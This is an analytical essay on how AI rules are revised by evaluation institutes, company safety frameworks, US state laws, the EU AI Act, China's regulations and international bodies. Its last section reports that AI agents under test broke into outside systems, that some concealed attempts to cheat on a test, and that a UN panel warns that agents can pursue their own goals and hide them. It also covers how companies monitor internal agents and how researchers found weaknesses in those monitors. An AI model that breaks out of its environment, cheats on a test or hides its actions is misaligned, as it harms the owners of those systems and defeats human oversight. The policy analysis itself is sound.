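The document, the International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is also narrow. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator uses an existing test. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and a model's propensities (how likely it is to behave in a certain way). It also leaves out expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results.

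Automated tests are a sensible place to start, since new evaluators will probably run them first. But an evaluator could follow all of this advice and still have no agreed method for testing whether an agent would attack other computers, as agents did in the break-ins of 2026. The network had tested agents a year earlier. When the network released the document, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said that members would next work on guidance with particular attention to agents.

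Supporters of the network can reply that it moves as fast as its fastest member, because members don't have to wait for a joint text. The US standards agency NIST published its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, as its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced. The draft also covers how to analyze and report results. The network's document builds on the draft and adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on how to draw out a model's full abilities.

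The reply is somewhat persuasive, because the secretary of commerce had told NIST's AI center to develop such guidelines only in June 2025, seven months before the draft. But the American draft appeared just six months before the network's document, and the network was still linking to it in July. By this account, the speed also came from one national agency, which drew mainly on its work with American companies, so the episode is little evidence of whether ten institutes learn faster by reviewing each other.

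It is also unclear why the other members followed the American approach. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the February consensus reflected many of its center's efforts and that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Members may have found the American methods the most convincing, or they may have wanted to keep the country with the most important developers involved, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which.

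The members divided the open questions among themselves. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about sharing information, and France about priorities. This saves effort, but it isn't parallel search as the models define it, because each question went to one member and nobody could compare rival answers.

Some lessons have reached developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites the language test in a brief on testing models in several languages. But citing the test is only a first step toward compliance, and no network member has to report whether evaluators in its country follow the joint guidance.

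### Company frameworks

Companies have revised their rules far more often. A frontier safety framework is a company's statement of which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later.

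The shared promise left each company free to choose its own thresholds and safeguards, much as the theory recommends. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of these frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, eleven include measures against theft of model weights, and eight name conditions for halting development. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

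The similarities suggest copying but don't prove it, because every company started from METR's proposal and the Seoul promise. The frameworks also differ. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. In a peer review, the reviewers would ask both companies what evidence had led them in opposite directions, but no such review exists.

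Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, particularly often. It issued two new versions in 2025 and five more between February 24 and July 8, 2026, four to six weeks apart, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). No treaty body revises its rules nearly as often, even under the ozone treaty, which allows quick adjustments.

The most important of these revisions, version 3.0 of February 2026, removed a safeguard, Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause. Under the original policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. An executive told TIME that such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing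 development*.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. It also added some obligations. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports, external review of those reports, and safety measures the company recommends for the whole industry. Outsiders get more information than before, but no promise that the company will stop if that information is worrying.

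Whether this was learning depends on what the pause was for. If it was meant to keep Anthropic's own models from causing harm, competitors' behavior is no evidence that it would have failed. Anthropic's argument is stronger if the pause was meant to protect the world from any developer's models, because a pause by one company does little in a weakest-link problem. But Anthropic never carried out a pause under the policy, so it had no results to learn from, and commercial pressure would have led to the same revision.

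Other companies had already moved in this direction. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard for the rest. This reverses the rolling best-practice rule, under which the most careful company's methods become the minimum for everyone. These clauses are probably the best evidence in AI for the argument that only a common authority can hold every developer to a rule. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

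The Seoul promise was also weakly enforced. The original signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, 20 companies had made the promise, but eight of them were still missing from METR's list, and nobody had penalized them.

Companies seldom review each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their safety tests on each other's models and published the results. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. The agreement would have covered only these two companies' models, not their frameworks.

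Outside evaluators do more of this work. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. One of its researchers also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Findings like these can quickly improve one company's safeguards, but experimentalist governance would also require other developers to explain whether their systems have the same weaknesses.

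### California, New York and Washington

American states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. GovAI counts SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that built on company frameworks. It took a little over two years to get from Anthropic's first policy to a binding rule in California, which is quick for a legislature.

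SB 53 lets companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so SB 53 did not stop it from dropping that policy's pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect.

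California revised its approach before it had a law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. From 2027, state officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, and they must publish an anonymized summary of the safety incidents companies report. Only the legislature can change the definitions, but these requirements give it a regular occasion to do so and evidence to draw on.

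New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature replace much of the text with language based on California's law, which it did in early 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

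| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

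New York agreed to copy California's SB 53 before the law took effect, so the state cannot have been responding to evidence of how it worked. Governor Hochul wanted a common benchmark for both states, and companies had complained about conflicting rules. Those are reasonable motives, but they have little to do with learning. The agreement also dropped the boldest experiment, New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases. If the ban had applied in only one state, researchers might have found out whether it prevented any harm or merely delayed useful products.

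The states are unlikely to learn much from the remaining differences either, because both laws apply to the same few companies. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily send the same report to California. Companies may therefore meet the stricter deadline in both states without California changing its law. That would help detect incidents but leave no separate group of companies to compare.

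Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could end these experiments. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a similar attempt to add preemption to a defense bill failed in December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. His executive order cannot overturn a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

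The threat probably affects states anyway. A legislator who expects a lawsuit has a reason to copy a law that companies have already accepted instead of trying a new one. A patchwork of state laws also puts pressure on developers. It works somewhat like a penalty default, because developers dislike following many different rules and so have a reason to accept a national standard in exchange for preemption. They would lose that incentive if Congress preempted the states without setting its own standard.

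### Which of the five steps are present

| Element | Institutes | Companies | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a shared problem | Yes, increasingly about measurement | Yes, at Seoul | Informal |
| Open-ended common goals | For test methods only | Yes | No, but much shared text |
| Different local rules | Yes, but the network does not compare them | Yes | Few between California and New York |
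| Reporting and mutual review | Of test methods only | Mostly by outsiders | Companies report to states; states do not review each other |
| Revision based on the review | Of test methods | Frequent, usually for other reasons | Not yet |
| Penalty default | None | None | Fines for companies; patchwork as a weak substitute |

By de Búrca and colleagues' standard, none of these networks is experimentalist. The institutes come closest, but they review how to measure models rather than their members' rules, which would be well worth comparing. The EU, for example, can legally demand information from developers, while the British institute depends largely on companies' consent to test their models before release. In a proper peer review, members would compare how many dangerous models each arrangement finds, and how soon. Adan and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, urging the network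 to work toward a consensus on what a good company framework contains. The members chose to work on evaluation methods instead, perhaps because disagreements about those are less political.

Secrecy makes a fuller review difficult. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would share the results widely, and that governments might withhold findings about cyberattacks from some members. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill could therefore lose access to the evidence it would need for a review. A legal right to test models would remove that risk, but the network cannot grant one.

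Nobody has proposed a strong penalty default for these networks either. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute plans to develop better ones with companies and other governments, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes the results could later inform formal standards. Trial solutions in European electricity regulation became binding law in a similar way, but the regulators there had the backing of the European Commission, and the AI institutes have no equivalent body to back them.

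These networks' record is therefore weak evidence against experimentalist governance, since nobody has tried it in full on frontier AI. It is better evidence of what happens when governments and companies cooperate without an authority behind them. The networks have found technical errors in weeks and revised test methods in months, but they took well over a year to agree on modest guidance. One company also dropped the commitment that would have restricted it most when competition made keeping it a disadvantage.

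## How binding AI rules have been revised in Europe and China

No global AI agency exists, so the nearest evidence on central rule-making comes from the European Union, whose AI law binds 27 countries, and from China. Both have an easier task than a global agency would. The EU already had a parliament, a court and decades of experience with common product rules before it regulated AI, and the Chinese government needs no other country's consent. If they revise AI rules slowly, a new international body would probably be even slower. It might be slow even if they are quick, because it would lack their powers.

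### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as grading exams or screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their version, which covers general-purpose AI but leaves the details for later |
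| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final content |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties |

The EU AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the EU's binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect 32 months later. Those duties became enforceable after another year. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

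The slow procedure gave legislators time to correct a serious omission. A law passed in early 2022 would have needed amending almost at once, which supports the view that early harmonization is premature. But developers had no binding duties under the Act while legislators were correcting it.

### Layers that change at different speeds

The AI Act's drafters tried to keep the law adaptable by moving many details out of its main text, much as treaty-makers put technical matters in annexes.

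| Layer | Who can change it | Time needed | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Parliament and Council | 39 months for the original, 8 for the first amendment | Amended once |
| Delegated acts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Compute threshold unchanged |
| Harmonized standards | European standards organizations | Requested in May 2023, due in April 2025 | Still delayed in July 2026 |
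| Code of Practice | AI Office, with independent experts and companies | 8 months from first draft to final text | First version still in use |

A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without new legislation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the two institutions have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. This resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, except that no member state can opt out. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

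Harmonized standards turn broad duties into technical instructions. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and a standard explains how to test for that. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are voluntary, but without them companies have to work out for themselves what the law requires. Committees of national experts, many from industry, write the standards by consensus, and they missed their deadline.

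The layers therefore depend on each other, and the slowest one delayed the rest, even though the design was meant to speed up revision. Companies could not easily comply with the Act while the standards were missing, and legislators eventually postponed the law to wait for them.

The Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Following it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show that they comply in another way. Most leading Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A mild penalty default gave the companies a reason to cooperate, since the Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

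### An old threshold and an unrevised Code

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic" risks. Very few models exceeded the threshold when negotiators settled on it in 2023.

In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief governments on updating the threshold for "systemic" AI models (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission listed a threshold review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026,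 with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months, it had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and there is no sign that the Commission had done so by early December, sixteen months after the planned briefing became public.

The legal procedure explains little of this delay. As in most of the older international regimes, the time went into deciding. The decision is difficult because a higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the strongest models but could also exempt dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. That focus matters because the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

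Leaving the threshold unchanged may therefore be defensible. A threshold that is too low creates extra paperwork for companies, but one that is too high could miss a dangerous model. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. California's law uses a threshold ten times higher, so the Commission could check which models only the European rule covers and whether any proved risky.

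The Code has not changed either. Its drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the final version had been due in May. It arrived only three weeks before the duties applied. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code "as appropriate" but sets no date for one.

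The Commission has so far preferred to clarify the Code. In February 2026, the AI Office set up a taskforce of signatories to help them apply it consistently (Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted the section on who inside a company should manage systemic risk, offering a checklist and drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. Such non-binding guidance can improve what companies do without changing the Code's text.

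The Code lets each developer pursue common goals in its own way, as experimentalist theory recommends. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The AI Office would probably learn more from common measures than from another revision of the safety rules.

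The Digital Omnibus should make the next version of the Code slightly easier to adopt. The Commission no longer approves codes through a formal legal act and only has to publish an assessment of whether they are adequate. The Code became easier to revise partly because it has little legal force, as the Commission gave up the option of granting a code general validity throughout the EU in exchange for the simpler procedure.

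### The Digital Omnibus in eight months

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law that amends several others at once, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The process took a little over eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but a dispute over how the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws delayed them. Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

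A deadline helped the EU institutions agree on the Omnibus. Most duties for high-risk AI would have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect. Without agreement, companies would have faced those duties without the standards they needed, and national authorities would have had to enforce them before they were ready. Hardly anybody wanted that outcome, so the date worked much like a penalty default. A revision without such a deadline might take considerably longer.

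The main change was to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions, moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved by a year to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission had proposed starting the duties based on when it decided that standards and other support were available, but no later than these two dates. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed, which lets companies plan with more certainty but prevents the duties from starting sooner if the standards are finished early.

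Coverage will also remain incomplete after these dates. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption should cover fewer systems as companies replace their products, but it gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and redesign as little as possible afterwards.

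### Learning, lobbying or lack of readiness

The preamble to the Omnibus presents the changes as lessons from experience. It is possible to read each of them less charitably.

| Change | Reason for calling it learning | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | Standards and national authorities were late | Companies wanted more time, and the duties had produced no results |
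| Weaker duty to train staff about AI | The duty had applied since February 2025 | Much of the evidence came from those who bear the cost |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | The apps had caused harm that the Act did not clearly prohibit | A scandal made the ban politically easy |
| More enforcement by the AI Office | Scattered supervision risked inconsistent decisions | The Commission gained power from national authorities |

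Lack of readiness explains much of the postponement. Legislators cited missing standards and guidance, and national authorities that did not yet exist. They learned that their timetable was unrealistic. But nobody had yet had to follow the high-risk duties, so there was no evidence on whether those duties protect people, and the delay does not count as learning about the rule itself under the definition used here.

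Lobbying probably mattered too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the measures as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, according to Uuk's summary of *New York Times* reporting, and the United States had also pressed for looser rules. If readiness had been the only concern, legislators could have kept the option of starting as soon as the standards were available. They also moved industrial machinery from the Act's main requirements to separate product rules, which standards delays alone would not explain.

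Lobbying only partly explains the changes, however. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. If companies had controlled the process, they would presumably have won deeper cuts. But a delay still helps them because it gives them another chance to seek those cuts before the duties apply.

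The training duty comes closer to a real test, because companies had to follow it for more than a year. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on the burden for smaller companies, which suggest that the old duty was expensive. Judging whether it was worthwhile would also have required checking whether it made employees use AI more competently.

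The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, is the strongest evidence of learning. The Commission's proposal did not include it. Weeks later, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok produce sexualized images of women and children on a large scale, and Parliament and the Council added a ban. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)), about eleven months after the scandal. That is faster than any of the treaty revisions. However, an app called DeepNude was already creating fake nude images in 2019, more than seven years before the ban applied, and legislators passed the original Act without a ban.

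The speed was also partly due to luck. The Commission has to review the list of banned practices regularly, but only Parliament and the Council can add to it. They could act quickly because they were already considering a bill to amend the Act. If the scandal had come a year later, the Commission would have needed to propose a new bill. The ban was also easy to agree on because few companies would publicly defend these apps. A limit on a profitable frontier model would face much more opposition.

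The ban's design may reduce the need for later revisions. It applies to systems built for this purpose, and to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Developers should therefore have to do more as methods improve, without a change in the law. This is close to Dorf and Sabel's rolling best-practice rule. Whether it works depends on how regulators and courts decide what the state of the art is, and it is too early to know.

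The Omnibus also centralized the regime further. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices in the EU and impose fines. National authorities that suspect a violation can ask it to act, and it has to tell them within four months whether it will. Ideally, authorities in 27 countries would look for problems and the AI Office would deal with them. But the office could become a bottleneck if it has too few investigators, because national authorities can no longer act in its place.

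### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act is a central regime, but on paper it also provides for experimentalist revision through regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. If it follows the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. The authorities must report each year on what they learned and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.

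Sandboxes have barely begun to inform revisions to the rules. Every member state was supposed to have one running by August 2026, alone or with others, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027. Spain began early, admitting twelve high-risk systems in 2025 and using the experience to write sixteen compliance guides, which it published that December. The guides may well help companies elsewhere, but they explain the existing rules and don't change them. The reasons legislators gave for the Omnibus included delays, costs and new harms, but no sandbox findings.

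In November 2026, member states used the AI Board, where national representatives meet, to share their experience with sandboxes, staff training and supervision (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Omnibus also lets countries write their own frameworks for real-world testing of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, as long as they notify the Commission. Running several frameworks at once could show which safeguards work, if the countries collect comparable data. The Commission had planned an EU-level sandbox from 2028 (European Commission), but the final law allows, but does not require, the AI Office to create one.

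A more basic limitation of sandboxes is that they test different products under mostly the same rule. To improve a rule, regulators need to compare how alternatives work on similar products. A sandbox can reveal that a requirement is unclear or impossible to meet, but it is much less likely to show that another requirement would prevent more harm. Companies also volunteer for sandboxes, so participants may be more careful than companies that stay away, and the results could mislead regulators much as unrepresentative trial sites did in China.

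Most research on older sandboxes has not measured whether they help regulators write better rules. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after joining. This is evidence that sandboxes help companies attract investors.

### China's provisional rules

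China regulated generative AI much faster than Europe did. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules applied from 15 August. Developers in Europe did not have comparable duties until two years later.

| Chinese rule | Draft | In force | Interval |
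|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months |

China's intervals average eight months, about as long as the Digital Omnibus took. The EU can therefore match China's pace when it amends an existing law under a deadline. China's advantage is mainly in introducing new rules, because its regulator can write a narrow rule for one technology under existing laws, while the EU began with a single law for nearly all uses of AI.

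The regulator changed its generative AI rules considerably between draft and final version. The draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and to retrain models within three months if they produced forbidden content. It also set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final measures instead call on developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also drop the three-month deadline and those specific fines, and they exempt systems not offered to the public in mainland China.

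Companies and scholars had pointed out that nobody could guarantee accuracy, so the regulator arguably learned from people who knew the technology better. But the government also wanted Chinese companies to catch up with American ones, and that goal would have led to many of the same changes. As in Europe, the rule changed before it had applied to anyone, so there is no evidence of how it worked to support either explanation.

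The word "interim" in the measures' title signals that the government expects to revise them, but they have no expiry date. The authorities have mostly added more detailed rules instead of rewriting the measures. In February 2024, a technical committee published security requirements that call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90 percent for the model's answers. These requirements became a national standard in 2025. In China too, the text revised most regularly was not binding. The committee published a voluntary framework on AI risks in September 2024 and a second version a year later.

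Chinese regulators can make companies comply quickly because many services need their approval before opening to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. An international body could not easily obtain this power of approval over companies from rival countries.

China's record is better evidence that it revises rules quickly than that it learns from experience. Its binding rules on generative AI deal largely with what models may say, including about politics, and much less with frontier risks such as loss of control. A regulator can check for forbidden answers by asking a model a list of questions, but can't use the list to check whether the model would behave safely in a situation nobody has tested. The authorities also publish little evidence about how their rules perform, and independent groups have less freedom to criticize the rules than in Europe. A bad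 rule could therefore spread across the country as quickly as a good one and stay in force longer than it would under more scrutiny.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI has no central authority like those in the EU and China. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves them wide discretion over private companies and exempts national security.

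The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This is a low threshold for a treaty, but the convention had not met it by the end of 2025, almost sixteen months after it opened for signature. China took a quarter of that time to draft its generative AI measures and bring them into force.

Revising the convention would be harder still. An amendment needs the approval of the organization's Committee of Ministers and then takes effect only after every party has accepted it. That is stricter than the two-thirds requirement that once stalled amendments to the maritime safety treaty. The parties will meet regularly to exchange information and can make recommendations, which may be enough for a treaty made up mostly of general principles. But if governments later wanted to add a specific duty,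 such as a test that every frontier model has to pass, a single party could block it for everyone by not accepting the amendment.

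## How rule-makers responded to the AI break-ins of 2026

Europe and China revised their AI rules at different times and for different reasons, so their speeds are hard to compare. In the summer of 2026, however, every rule-maker faced the same problem at about the same time. AI models under test broke into real computer systems belonging to other organizations, and companies, evaluators, governments and the UN all had to decide how to respond.

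### The incidents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some concealed their attempts to cheat on the test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 (Görgen, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, 2026).

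### Eighteen weeks of responses

The table covers the period from the end of July, when the disclosures were beginning, to early December.

| Actor | Date (2026) | Step | Binding? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | 18 September | Open letter on access to AI companies | No | Addressed to all frontier developers |
| UN scientific panel | 21 September | First thematic brief | No, advisory | Addressed to all UN members |
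| Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | 21 September | Joint call for control of frontier AI | No | More than 30 countries by mid-October |
| Singapore | 26 September | Proposal to explore a UN framework convention | Not yet a treaty | Potentially all UN members |
| White House and AI companies | 29 September | Joint commitment on internal controls and audits | "Morally" only | Six companies |
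| OpenAI | October | Wider monitoring of training and tests | Company policy | One company |
| Governments and companies in Paris | 9 November | Declaration on evaluation, incident reports and shutdown | No | Nine countries and nine companies |
| California | 16 November | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Under existing law, undecided | One company |
| UN secretary-general | November | Request for a global framework within a year | No | Addressed to all countries |
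| United Kingdom | 30 November | Proposed "Manchester Compact" | Not yet negotiated | G20 members first |
| OpenAI's leaders | 30 November | Proposed limits on AI capabilities | Not yet agreed | Laboratories that join |

OpenAI's new monitoring is the only step in the table that had clearly changed a developer's practice by December. Two outside researchers, from METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how the company watched its internal agents. They found that when they started, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. METR published their findings on 22 October. That month, OpenAI wrote that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The change took about three months, but it applies to only one company, which could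 reverse it without anyone else's approval.

Several company heads, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had meanwhile called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to admit several evaluation organizations that no developer owns and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. Evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees and could speak directly to the board. A company could redact their reports only for a limited time and only for reasons such as security or privacy. The letter also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Some signatories run organizations that might do this work, so they have an interest in the outcome as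 well as relevant experience.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, published its assessment three days after the letter. The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a real system had now met all three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. The panel reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but one of its members warned that such practices may not be enough as agents become more capable.

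### The joint call and the missing powers

On the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for stronger controls. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as its first supporters. By the next day there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them.

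The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution. They did not say who would make the testing mandatory, which matters because a company can rewrite its own protocol.

Mandatory testing before release is also a poor fit for the summer's incidents. The models broke into outside systems during company tests, so requiring more tests could increase the danger unless the test environments also improve. A rule based directly on these cases would cover how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing.

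The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment centers on internal controls and independent audits, and that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also describes the standards as voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen complains that the companies' own boards would handle the audits, and that no public authority would receive the reports or could impose sanctions.

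Six weeks later, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face itself. Google, Meta and xAI, which had signed at the White House, are not on the list, and neither are the United States, China and India.

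The Paris declaration fits the incidents better than the September call in one respect. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control "including during training and internal use", so the promise would apply even to models no customer has used. All the signatories also recognize the value of sharing information about serious incidents and warning signs, but they commit only to exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA considered the agreement too weak.

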